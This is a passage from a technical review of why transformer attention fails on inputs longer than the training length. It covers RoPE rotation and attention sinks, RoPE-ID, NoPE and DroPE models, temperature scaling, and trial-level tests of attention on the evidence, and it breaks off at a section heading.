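Wertheimer and colleagues studied longer inputs in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose training length was 8,192 tokens, with checks on Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B. Before rotation, the keys in each head formed one tight cluster and the queries formed another, on roughly opposite sides of the origin. We might have expected queries and keys to point in all directions, with a query lining up only with the keys it matches. On average, a single direction accounted for more than 75% of each cluster's spread around the origin.

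Most dot products between queries and keys are therefore negative. The first token's key is much shorter than the others, so its dot product is near zero and is the largest by default. If an ordinary key has a logit of −6, a key that points the same way but is a tenth as long has a logit of −0.6 and gets about 220 times the weight. A key that matches the query only has to be at right angles to it to outweigh the sink. Its logit is then 0, which gives it 1.8 times the sink's weight.

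This would also help explain why QK-norm weakened the sink in Cohere's model. Normalising each head's keys to the same length means the sink's key can't be shorter than the others, so only its direction can give it a higher attention score.

Rotation disturbs this arrangement because it moves tokens at different positions by different angles. Within the training length, the clusters spread out a little, but the model had learned to place them so that rotation pushed queries and keys further apart. The average cosine between queries and keys fell until the training length (2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for Llama and Gemma) and then rose. Before rotation, vectors from the same runs kept roughly the same arrangement at every length, so the change comes mainly from the rotation rather than from the model producing different queries and keys for long inputs.

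To measure the spread in all 128 dimensions, Wertheimer and colleagues use the stable rank. If $X$ is the matrix of a head's keys and $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are its singular values, which measure how far the keys extend in each principal direction, then

$$\mathrm{srank}(X)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 if all keys lie along one line and 128 if they extend equally in every direction. Rotation doesn't change the length of any key, so the numerator stays the same. But the rotation spreads the keys over more directions, which reduces $\sigma_1$ and raises the stable rank.

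Wertheimer and colleagues prove how much rotation raises the stable rank of keys that all start on one line, as the input grows without limit. If the line lies within a single pair of coordinates, rotation spreads the keys around a circle and the stable rank rises from 1 to 2. If the line extends equally into all 64 pairs, the stable rank rises to 128. In Llama 3, the stable rank of the keys rose steadily with length, as the theorem suggests.

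Inputs of practical length never come close to the theoretical limit. With Llama 3's base, about 35 pairs complete a turn within 8,192 tokens and about 46 within 65,536, while the slowest pair needs around three million. The damage therefore seems to come from the pairs in between, which leave the range of angles they covered in training long before every pair has completed a turn.

As the clusters overlap, some keys line up with queries by chance. After rotation, the highest dot product for each query rose steadily with input length. More keys tend to raise the maximum by chance, but this can't explain the rise, because the maximum over the same keys stayed flat without rotation. The sink's attention weight varied widely but stably up to 8,000 tokens, then fell sharply and decayed towards zero. When Wertheimer and colleagues computed the weights without rotation, the sink's weight stayed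 roughly constant.

That comparison also distinguishes a lost sink from dilution. Both calculations divide attention among the same number of tokens, so dilution alone would have lowered the sink's weight in both. The comparison can't show whether losing the sink causes the model to fail. The sink loses weight because the logits of irrelevant tokens have risen, and those tokens would take attention from the evidence even in a head without a sink.

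### A RoPE that stays within its training range

Wertheimer and colleagues derive two requirements from this account for a model that has to work past its training length. The clusters must stay somewhat separated however long the input is, and they must already reach their closest approach during training. Their modified encoding, RoPE-ID, meets the first requirement by leaving half of each head's coordinates unrotated. It meets the second by rotating the other half fast, with wavelengths from 32 to 2,048 tokens, so even the slowest pair completes two turns within the 4,096-token training length.

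They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and tested them on RULER without further training.

| Encoding | 1B, 4,000 tokens | 1B, 8,000 | 1B, 16,000 | 3B, 4,000 | 3B, 8,000 | 3B, 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 39.7 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| RoPE on half the coordinates | 43.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Fast RoPE on all coordinates | 16.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
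| RoPE-ID | 39.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 | 44.9 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| RoPE-ID with temperature scaling | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| RoPE extended with YaRN | 40.2 | 35.6 | 30.3 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |

Neither part of the modification works alone. Leaving half the coordinates unrotated improved scores within the training length, but beyond it the slow pairs in the other half still reached new angles and the model collapsed. Making every pair fast avoided the collapse but hurt retrieval even at 4,000 tokens, because every coordinate's match then changed with distance. This result agrees with *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024), which found that a model with an unsuitable base can keep a low perplexity on long inputs but lose the ability to retrieve from them.

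This is a reason for caution about another result from Oka and colleagues. They trained models on 512-token inputs and tested them at 1,512 tokens, where a base of 512 gave a perplexity of 21.2, compared with 43.6 for a base of 10,000. At 512 tokens, the smaller base was slightly worse, with a perplexity of 19.6 compared with 19.4. The better perplexity past the training length may come from stable attention to nearby text, with no gain in retrieval.

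Temperature scaling gives an estimate of how much dilution matters. It multiplies all logits by

$$\left(1+0.1\ln\frac{n}{4096}\right)^2$$

for inputs of $n$ tokens beyond 4,096, or by 1.30 at 16,384 tokens. That is more than the 1.17 needed to offset dilution in the simplest case, one relevant token among equal distractors. In the smaller model, scaling recovered about two thirds of what RoPE-ID had lost since 4,000 tokens, at both longer lengths. On one single-needle task at 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 19% to 99%.

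There seem to be two problems, unfamiliar rotation and dilution. Unfamiliar rotation is by far the larger one just past the training length, where it brings ordinary RoPE's score almost to zero. Dilution becomes visible once the encoding no longer causes a collapse, and it does more harm as inputs grow. Liu and colleagues' experiment with windows on linear layers showed the same order. The table lacks results for ordinary RoPE with temperature scaling alone, which would strengthen the evidence, and sharper attention may also help for reasons other than dilution.

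The sink's role in RoPE-ID's higher scores is less certain. Wertheimer and colleagues repeated their cluster measurements on the trained models and found that RoPE-ID kept queries and keys apart, but fewer accidental matches could explain the scores as well as a working sink could. On LongBench, a set of more realistic tasks, RoPE-ID also maintained its score past 4,000 tokens, although YaRN scored higher in the larger model.

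### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

The cluster account explains a failure that begins at the training length. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, September 2026) describes weaknesses that exist at any length and get worse as inputs grow. It builds on *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) and focuses on two failures.

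Take a query and two keys, keep all three vectors fixed, and place both keys at the same distance $m$. Let $D(m)$ be the logit of the key that the query prefers at distance zero, minus the logit of the other. A semantic reversal occurs wherever $D(m)$ is negative, because distance alone has made the query prefer the wrong key. Positional insensitivity is the opposite weakness. It occurs when moving a key by one token changes its logit $S$ too little to notice:

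$$\frac{|S(m+1)-S(m)|}{U}<\zeta$$

Here $U$ measures the combined size of the contributions from all coordinate pairs, and $\zeta$ is a chosen threshold.

Fast pairs cause the reversals. Over a long window they turn so many times that their total contribution behaves like random noise with a mean of zero. If their combined size is $U_H$, the variance of the noise is about $U_H^2/2$. For example, if the slow pairs give the right key a constant lead of 3 and $U_H=2$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 and reverses the preference at 1.7% of distances. If the window then grows until a slow pair that had contributed 1 to the lead also turns many times, the lead falls to 2, the standard deviation rises to 1.58, and the preference reverses at about 10% of distances.

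A head could avoid reversals by relying only on slow pairs, but it would barely distinguish neighbouring positions. Yuyang Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each such comparison has a maximum length beyond which at least one of these failures is unavoidable. The theorem covers only one comparison in one head, so a model could still avoid reversals in some heads and distinguish neighbouring positions in others, or split the two tasks between layers, as Cohere's hybrid does.

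The accounts involve different pairs and different causes. Fast pairs pass through all their angles in training, so a model has some chance to learn to tolerate the noise. The cluster account concerns slower pairs at angles that did not occur in training, which better explains why ordinary RoPE fell from 39.7 to 0.01 when the input only doubled in length. Reversals better explain problems within the training length. The accounts overlap in the pairs that start to complete full turns as the input grows, since these pairs both leave their old range and begin to act as noise.

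Yuyang Wu and colleagues applied the theory to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, calculating both weaknesses on 49 task settings. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.66. Reasoning tasks ranked as more vulnerable to reversal, and retrieval among several keys as more vulnerable to positional insensitivity. The retrieval result agrees with Enouen and Galhotra's finding that pure RoPE did best when keys looked alike, where position helps to tell them apart.

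They then strengthened or weakened the fast pairs in selected heads, according to each task's predicted weakness. Accuracy rose in 63% of settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 65% for Llama, by up to 25. But these results use the best of several candidate strengths, compared on the same examples. This selection would produce some gains by chance, so the figures are an upper estimate of how much the diagnosis helps.

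### Why rescaling keeps attention familiar

If new angles cause the collapse, slowing the rotation should prevent it. Position interpolation with a factor of 4 does this by giving two tokens 8,000 apart the rotation that tokens 2,000 apart had in training. Xinyi Wu and colleagues describe interpolation as widening each pair's range while making it less precise. They argue that it works when the useful relationships in a longer text are stretched versions of those in shorter ones, which is roughly true of natural language. Interpolation should help less on a task where the relevant token is always a fixed distance away.

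In 2024, Zhong and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B's average attention pattern was erratic at 8,000 tokens, about twice its training length. With position interpolation, YaRN or a larger RoPE base, the pattern returned to the one the model had at 2,000 tokens. They also measured how far each version was from two reference models.

| Encoding in Llama 2 | Divergence from unmodified Llama 2 at 2,000 tokens | Divergence from Llama 3 at 8,000 tokens |
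|---|---|---|
| Unmodified RoPE | 0.00 | 2.57 |
| Position interpolation | 1.29 | 2.29 |
| YaRN | 0.05 | 1.72 |
| Larger base | 0.06 | 1.68 |

The scale of these divergences is unclear, so only their order is meaningful. Llama 3 was trained on 8,000-token inputs, so the second column suggests that rescaling brings its attention closer to that of a model trained on longer inputs. Interpolation is the worst of the three methods at both lengths, probably because it also slows the fast-rotating pairs.

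Rescaling can preserve the sink for the same reason. Wertheimer and colleagues point out that interpolation and YaRN keep the slow pairs within the angles covered in training, so the clusters stay apart in those coordinates. Raising the base has a similar effect, which could explain why Cohere's RoPE model still had a strong sink at 128,000 tokens while the unextended Llama 3 lost its sink soon after 8,000.

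By our calculation, raising the base from 10,000 to 2 million, as Cohere did, makes the slowest pair turn only 4 degrees over 128,000 tokens, compared with 47 degrees over 8,192 tokens with the old base. Every pair that made fewer than about 11 turns over 8,192 tokens with the old base now turns no further over 128,000. The faster pairs do turn further, but they had already passed through every angle within 8,192 tokens.

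Cohere's fine-tuning on longer inputs could also have restored the sink by itself. But the RoPE layers of Cohere's hybrid had similar fine-tuning and kept the base of 10,000, and they had lost their sink by 32,000 tokens. This suggests that the change of base restored the sink, although a sink may also be less necessary in a hybrid's RoPE layers when its NoPE layers have one. Measuring the clusters in both models would help to decide between these explanations.

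At 128,000 tokens, Cohere's RoPE model kept its attention sink but put almost no attention on the evidence. Zhong and colleagues found that models with rescaled RoPE failed needle-in-a-haystack tests on very long inputs, often where attention entropy was high. Fine-tuning on 32,000-token inputs instead of 4,000-token ones, with the same total number of tokens, lowered the entropy and improved retrieval.

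Training at the full length doesn't remove the decline either. Wertheimer and colleagues fine-tuned their 1-billion-parameter models in stages up to 128,000 tokens. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, the YaRN model's RULER score still fell from 43.3 to 12.3, and the RoPE-ID model's fell from 39.5 to 19.8. Applying YaRN-style rescaling to RoPE-ID gave the best scores at every length, but they also fell, from 47.1 to 29.2.

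## Observation: attention in NoPE models beyond the training length

A NoPE model doesn't rotate queries and keys, so longer inputs can't introduce rotation angles that were absent from training. We might expect such a model to handle longer inputs without rescaling, and the first broad comparison of position encodings seemed to support this.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten synthetic tasks, such as copying words, adding numbers and sorting. In most tasks, training examples had lengths up to 20 and test examples had lengths up to 40. On the unseen lengths, NoPE had the best average rank. T5's relative bias, which adds a learned number to the logit for each distance, was second. ALiBi was in the middle and RoPE did poorly.

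NoPE's attention patterns were also closest to those of T5's relative bias and far from those of RoPE. But the comparison used only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so two models could seem alike even if only one head per layer matched.

These experiments did not include ordinary text, retrieval from documents or inputs of thousands of tokens. Without such long inputs, they hardly tested dilution. A token whose logit is 10 above all the others gets more than 0.99 of the attention in a 100-token input, but 0.73 in an 8,000-token input.

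### Entropy and loss rise together

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, studied a more realistic NoPE model. It had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, in inputs of 2,048 tokens. Its design and training data matched those of TinyLlama, a small open model, except that TinyLlama uses RoPE. The two models had almost the same average score on short commonsense tasks (46.2 and 46.1).

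Wang and colleagues measured attention entropy separately for each query position and averaged it over texts and heads. A token at position $i$ can attend to $i$ tokens, so a single long text provides a measurement at every length. In the NoPE model, entropy and loss both began to rise sharply at about 2,400 tokens, 20% past the training length. In the RoPE model, this happened about 10% past the training length. When they rescaled the RoPE frequencies, neither curve rose sharply.

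They then multiplied all the NoPE model's logits by a constant, which concentrates attention. A factor of 1.2 moved both turning points past 4,000 tokens. Longer inputs needed larger factors, about 1.5 at four times the training length and 1.8 at eight times, but these larger factors made predictions on short inputs much worse.

Using the same factor for every head is a crude correction, because some heads normally concentrate on a few tokens while others, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention almost evenly. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each of the 704 heads its own factor. They trained only these factors, on longer texts, for 200 steps and at most 30 million tokens. Each factor started at the best shared value and could not fall below 1. The table shows perplexity on books.

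| Model | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 14.5 | 491 | 489 | 600 |
| RoPE with YaRN, no further training | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.1 |
| NoPE | 14.6 | 327 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, all logits × 1.2 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 514 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, all logits × 1.8 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 69.1 | 199 |
| NoPE, one factor per head | 18.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 30.4 |

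The separate factors prevented the collapse, but YaRN did better at every length. With these factors, the model found a five-digit number hidden among irrelevant sentences in 81% of trials. But the extra text didn't help on LongBench, where the model scored 17.0 with the extended context and the original model scored 18.3 with inputs cut to 2,000 tokens.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the spread of attention causes the failure, but three of their results complicate this. First, the separate factors gave a lower loss than a single factor but a higher average entropy, so the best distribution isn't simply the most concentrated one, as Liu and colleagues' results with hybrids also suggested. Second, the unmodified NoPE model still found the hidden number well at up to twice its training length, even though its perplexity had risen there from 15 to 327. Third, letting the factors fall below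 1 improved perplexity at 16,000 tokens from 30.4 to 25.9 but reduced accuracy on the hidden number from 81% to 53%. The second and third results indicate that perplexity is a poor guide to retrieval in these models.

### Why a model without rotation fails

Dilution alone can't explain such a sudden rise in entropy. If every logit stayed the same and the extra text resembled the earlier text, adding 20% more tokens would reduce any token's weight by at most a sixth. The weight would also decline smoothly, with no turning point near the training length.

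The correction is also larger than dilution requires. At $s$ times the training length, the best single factor was about $1+0.40\ln s$. A head that gives half its attention to one token among 2,047 equal distractors needs a factor of only about $1+0.13\ln s$ to keep that weight as the input grows.

So the logits themselves probably change. In a NoPE model, they can change only if the queries and keys do, and these depend on position because the model infers position from the causal mask. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to isolate this inferred signal. The researchers averaged the internal representation at each position over 32,000 texts, so that differences in content largely cancelled out, and called the result a positional vector. They made their NoPE model by removing RoPE from a TinyLlama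 checkpoint and training it on another 50 billion tokens, in inputs of 2,048 tokens.

After the NoPE model's first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct positional vectors, but by the seventh layer every position had one. When Dong and colleagues removed the first four tokens' values from attention, perplexity rose from 7.6 to over 1,000. Removing the values of the next 250 or so tokens raised it only to 9.0. In a matching RoPE model, removing the first four tokens' values raised perplexity from 6.1 to 12.0. The sink tokens therefore seem to supply much of a NoPE model's information about position, in addition to any role as a default place for idle heads to attend.

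Past 2,048 tokens, the positional vectors quickly diverged from all those within the training length. In the fifth layer, the average attention pattern no longer had a sink or gave more weight to nearby tokens. Removing the positional vectors from queries and keys on short inputs had also weakened both features, which suggests that the change in the vectors caused the loss.

Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction from the background section shows how this could happen. A head that attends evenly outputs $1/t$ at position $t$, which gives later layers the token's position. In training, this output never falls below 1/2,048. At position 4,096, dilution of the first token's weight reduces it to 1/4,096, a value that later layers never received in training. Doubling the first token's exponential would bring the output back to almost exactly 1/2,048, so a change in temperature can restore the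 position signal as well as sharpen attention.

An experiment by Dong and colleagues, who scaled only the initial tokens' logits, supports this account. With a factor of 1.2 at 4,096 tokens, perplexity was 9.8, compared with 9.0 when they scaled all logits. If the initial tokens' logits are positive, scaling them takes weight away from all other tokens, including relevant ones, so it can't work by protecting those from dilution. At 8,192 tokens, scaling only the initial tokens' logits did much worse than scaling all of them (32.8 compared with 17.9), so the position signal isn't the whole problem. These results are perplexities, and retrieval might depend more on dilution.

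### Overfitting to position

If NoPE models fail because they rely on positions inferred in training, more training could make the problem worse. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* found results consistent with this in models with 345 million parameters and a training length of 8,000 tokens. A small network learned to predict each token's position from the model's internal representations. Its error was 40% lower than that of a constant guess after 10,000 training steps of the model, and 47% lower after 30,000. Over the same period, the NoPE model's average retrieval score rose from 82% to 89% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42% to 1% at 128,000.

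The comparison model used HoPE, an encoding that rotates only the fast pairs. Its error reduction stayed at about 14% to 15%, and it still retrieved well far beyond the training length. Wang and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since the coefficient in their best scaling factor rose from 0.30 after 10,000 steps to 0.40 after 50,000. But both findings are correlations, and other changes during training could have made the models worse at long inputs.

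*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* measured entropy in a NoPE model with sparse attention. Each query attended to about 2,500 tokens regardless of input length, made up of the most recent 512 tokens and 32 chunks of 63 tokens. Entropy still changed by an average of 0.68 nats between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and by 1.45 nats between 8,000 and 64,000. With HoPE, it changed by only 0.20 nats between 8,000 and 64,000. The number of attended tokens was fixed in both models, so it can't explain the difference.

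In a task with several keys, the share of evidence passages that ranked first among the chunks in at least one layer also fell, from 78.5% at 8,000 tokens to 27.5% at 64,000, although 96% were still in the top eight. The HoPE model's share rose from 91% to 95.5%, even though it had the same number of competing chunks, which would make first place harder to keep as inputs grew. Most NoPE models use full attention, where the evidence would have to compete with every token.

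### Removing RoPE after pretraining

NoPE models perform worse on ordinary text, which gives developers a reason to train with RoPE even if they don't want to use RoPE on long inputs. In December 2025, the company Sakana AI proposed DroPE, which uses RoPE for most of pretraining, removes it from every layer and then trains the model briefly at the original training length.

The argument for removal in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* concerns the slow pairs. To keep their angles familiar at $s$ times the training length, any rescaling method has to slow them by a factor of at least $s$. At distance $m$, this changes the angle of a pair with frequency $\theta$ by

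$$m\theta\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

so the change grows with distance. Suppose that a pair turns 90 degrees over 2,048 tokens, and we halve its speed. At a distance of 100 tokens, the angle goes from 4.4 to 2.2 degrees and its cosine barely changes. At 2,000 tokens, it goes from 88 to 44 degrees and the cosine rises from 0.04 to 0.72. Since content matching relies mainly on slow pairs, rescaling alters matches with distant tokens most.

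The paper illustrates this with two heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B. YaRN hardly changed the average attention of a positional head but shifted a content-matching head's attention among the tokens around the needle. On a needle test with inputs up to twice the training length, YaRN without further training did about as well as cutting the input to the original length.

A shift in attention need not destroy retrieval, although the paper calls this failure inevitable. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* applied YaRN to a full-attention RoPE model, also without further training. At twice the training length, accuracy rose from zero to 99% with a single needle and from zero to 93% with several keys. At sixteen times the training length, the scores were still 44% and 39%. The developers had included retrieval tasks in that model's training data, which may have made its retrieval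 more robust.

To test DroPE, Sakana AI trained 494-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens, using inputs of 1,024 tokens. It removed the position encoding from the DroPE model after 14 billion tokens. That model's final perplexity was 21.73, compared with 21.72 for the model trained with RoPE throughout and 23.77 for the one trained with NoPE throughout. The table shows the models' success rates, in percent, on needle tests at twice the training length.

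| Model | Several keys requested | One key requested | Several values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| NoPE | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

The team also converted SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters and a training length of 2,048 tokens. In single-needle retrieval, the converted model scored 74.9% at twice that length, 55.0% at four times and 52.2% at eight times. The original model with YaRN scored 48.3%, 25.6% and 12.2% at the same lengths. This comparison favours DroPE, because the converted model had at least 30 billion tokens of extra training and had QK-norm added. Across all LongBench tasks, its advantage was small (13.8 compared with 13.1 for YaRN).

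Even DroPE needs an adjustment for length. At test time, the researchers multiplied the logits by $1+0.412\ln s$ in the model they trained from scratch and by $1+0.103\ln s$ in the converted SmolLM. Dong and colleagues' NoPE model, which also had RoPE removed after pretraining, shows why scaling matters. Without scaling, the model's perplexity on books rose from 11.9 at 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096. Scaling by a factor of 1.2 reduced the perplexity at 4,096 tokens to 17.1.

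That model also had a clear sink within its training length, so a sink can survive the removal of RoPE or form again afterwards. Less is known about large activations. An informal comparison of Llama-2-7B with its DroPE version counted coordinates of queries and keys that were more than five times the average size. The DroPE version had 39% fewer in its queries and 11% fewer in its keys. Setting these coordinates to zero raised perplexity from 1.3 to 1,508 in the original model, but only from 1.5 to 23 in the DroPE version.

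In a smaller test with 20 trials, replacing the largest coordinate in each head with an average value cut the original model's recall of a hidden number from 100% to zero. The DroPE version's recall was 60% both before and after the change, so its retrieval evidently depends less on these coordinates. The comparison did not cover the massive activations on the sink token, which are a separate phenomenon.

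### How the two failures differ

A common account is that attention scores change with distance in RoPE models, whereas attention in NoPE models simply spreads over more tokens. The best support comes from Wang and colleagues' temperature tests. A single temperature factor extended the NoPE model to twice its training length, but no factor from 0.8 to 1.4 noticeably moved the point at which the RoPE model's entropy rose. In the sparse models, accuracy also fell faster with RoPE. At twice the training length, single-needle accuracy was zero with RoPE and 92% with NoPE, and NoPE accuracy fell to 44% at four times the length.

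But attention spreads in RoPE models too. *Anti-Periodic Positional Encoding* (2026) found that retrieval collapsed just past the training length of 2,048 tokens with every encoding it tested. NoPE's average score was 2.5% at 3,072 tokens and zero from 4,096 onwards. In the layer that performed retrieval, normalised attention entropy rose from 0.54 at 2,048 tokens to 0.85 at 3,072. If the logits had stayed the same and the extra tokens had resembled the rest, entropy could have reached only about 0.71. Widely spread attention can therefore be a sign that the logits have changed.

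Rotation changes the attention logits in a RoPE model even if the query and key stay the same. A NoPE model has no rotation, so its logits change only when the query and key do. The position signal in these vectors depends on how earlier layers divided their attention.

The full-attention HoPE model in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* suggests what dilution does when these other problems are small. It has no unfamiliar angles, and its internal representations carry less information about absolute position than NoPE's. Its single-needle accuracy fell from 99% at twice the training length to 75% at four times and 1% at eight times, as average entropy rose from 4.4 nats at the training length to 7.1. Multiplying each query by $1+0.1\ln s$, a much smaller correction than Wang and colleagues' NoPE model needed, restored accuracy at eight times the training length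 to 100%.

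## Prediction: does attention on the evidence explain failure?

Most of the results so far compare averages over many trials. Average attention and average accuracy can fall together even if the trials with the least attention on the evidence aren't the ones the model gets wrong. A stricter test measures attention and error on the same trial. In November 2026, Yinuo Liu did this for 126,473 trials with five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

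### Same length, different text

Each input contains one sentence of evidence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random depth, and ends by asking for that code. Yinuo Liu compared the probability $p$ that a model gives to the correct number in a long input with the probability it gives when the input contains only the evidence and the question:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{long}}}$$

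This difference is the loss. A loss of 0.69 nats means that the probability has halved.

For a given length and evidence position, the inputs differ only in their filler. Neutral filler is random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler is a series of sentences in the same form as the evidence, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns. A third version masks the neutral filler so that no later token can attend to it, but the filler still counts toward token positions. The table shows median losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, with random numbers as the neutral filler.

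| Filler | Loss in nats | Probability of the answer, relative to the short input |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| Neutral, masked | 1.20 | 30% |
| Competing, visible | 4.76 | 0.9% |

Accuracy with visible neutral filler stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but competing filler cut it to between 0.11 and 0.21. Three of the other models also handled neutral filler up to 4,000 tokens. The exception, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens.

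There are only 51 nouns to choose from, so some competing sentences give a second code for the noun in the question. Inputs of 2,048 tokens contain 3.2 of these conflicts on average, and inputs of 32,768 tokens contain about 50. These conflicts cause nearly all the harm from competing sentences. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a conflict and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. The number of added sentences that shared only the format explained less than 0.3% of the variation in loss. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a conflict, so we don't know whether sentences that share only the format become harmful at greater lengths.

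The conflicts make the result harder to interpret. If a text gives two codes for the river and nothing marks one of them as the evidence, the question has no single correct answer. With $k$ conflicts, the lowest average loss any model could achieve is about $\log(k+1)$, which it would reach by giving every code the same probability. The table compares this minimum with the losses of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

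| Conflicts | Loss from an equal split | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.26 |

At 32,000 tokens, splitting probability equally over about 51 codes would give a loss of 3.9 nats, out of the 4.76 reported. Much of the loss therefore comes from ambiguity that no distribution of attention could remove. The rest suggests that the model puts too much probability on one code, often the wrong one. The reported accuracy is higher than random guessing among 51 codes would give, so it probably measures something easier than producing the whole code.

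### Evidence mass as a predictor

Yinuo Liu then tested how well $\log(1/a^*)$ predicts the loss, where $a^*$ is the average attention mass on the evidence in the eight selected heads. Each $R^2$ value is the share of the variance in loss that one predictor explains by itself, for inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens.

| Model | $R^2$, evidence mass | $R^2$, log length | Slope for evidence mass |
|---|---|---|---|
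| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.35 | 0.03 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.58 | 0.05 | 2.22 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.41 | 0.07 | 1.68 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.35 | 0.02 | 3.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.45 | 0.08 | 2.75 |

With a slope of 2.22, halving the evidence mass cuts the probability of the answer to about a fifth. If the slope were 1, the probability would fall in proportion to the mass. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the mass still explained about a third of the variance in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, while log length explained 2% to 3%.

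The low values for length are limited evidence that length matters little in this task, because each analysis covers only a fourfold range of lengths, and a predictor that varies little can't explain much. The near-zero effect of neutral filler on performance is better evidence.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence mass fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short input, and then rose steeply. Yinuo Liu concludes that the model tolerates a moderate fall in attention and then fails abruptly. But 0.35 is also close to the evidence's share if one other sentence received equal attention. If a head gives the evidence 0.7 in a short input, adding one copy of the evidence sentence reduces this to $0.7/1.7$, or 0.41, and adding two reduces it to 0.29. The threshold could therefore mark the point at which the question becomes ambiguous rather than the minimum attention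 the model needs.

The same objection applies to the $R^2$ values. A conflicting sentence takes attention from the evidence and also makes another answer plausible, so evidence mass and loss would be correlated even if attention itself had no effect on loss. Once we know the evidence mass, the number of conflicts adds at most 0.04 to $R^2$. This is consistent with conflicts doing harm by drawing attention away, but Yinuo Liu doesn't report how much the number of conflicts explains by itself. In inputs with no conflict, evidence mass explains only 2% to 10% of the variance in loss, but losses there are small, so there is little to explain. A better test would use only trials with exactly one conflict and check whether less attention on the evidence still goes with a larger loss.

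### Competition without contradiction

Other experiments avoid this ambiguity by removing distractors that contain an answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with one passage that answers a question and many that don't. For hard distractors, they used Wikipedia passages on the same topic, after a language model had screened out any that contained the answer. The rest of the input is either a few repeated sentences or random Wikipedia passages.

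Accuracy fell most sharply when hard distractors replaced the first tenth of the filler. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, this replacement caused 58% of the total drop. To find out why, Gao and colleagues measured attention logits in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The logits for the answer passage were 7 to 10 higher than those for the repeated filler, but only 2 to 3 higher than those for the hard distractors. The two gaps differed by an average of 5.83, so a hard-distractor token got about 340 times the attention weight of a repeated-filler token.

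Suppose that the answer passage has $T_g$ tokens and the distractors have $T_d$, of which a share $p$ is hard. If $\Delta_e$ and $\Delta_h$ are the answer's leads over easy and hard tokens, and we ignore the sink and the question, its attention mass is

$$m=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{T_d}{T_g}\left[(1-p)\,e^{-\Delta_e}+p\,e^{-\Delta_h}\right]}$$

Suppose a 125-token passage sits among 128,000 distractor tokens, with a lead of 8.5 over easy distractors and 2.67 over hard ones. The attention mass on the passage is 0.83 when no distractors are hard, 0.12 when a tenth are and 0.01 when all are. Most of the drop comes while the share of hard distractors is still small, as it did for accuracy.

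However, the formula doesn't explain the results when the team shortened the inputs. They gradually removed hard distractors from one set of inputs, which started with 80% hard distractors, and only random passages from another, which started with 20%. As the inputs shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both sets. By our calculation, the number of tokens in hard distractors fell by four fifths in the first set but stayed at about 26,000 in the second, so attention on the answer should have improved far more in the first. Gao and colleagues conclude that length matters more than the exact share of hard distractors once an input contains many of them. Another possibility is that random passages compete more strongly for attention than the repeated sentences used for the logit measurements.

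In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) held the number of passages at 20 and their length at about 50 words. Phi-2, a small open model, gave exactly the right answer to 52.5% of questions when it received only the relevant passage, and to 24.5% when it also received 19 hard distractors. Replacing 15 of the distractors with weaker passages raised the score to 30.5%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. The four remaining hard distractors could explain much of the remaining loss, given how quickly accuracy fell in Gao and colleagues' tests.

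### Masking the filler

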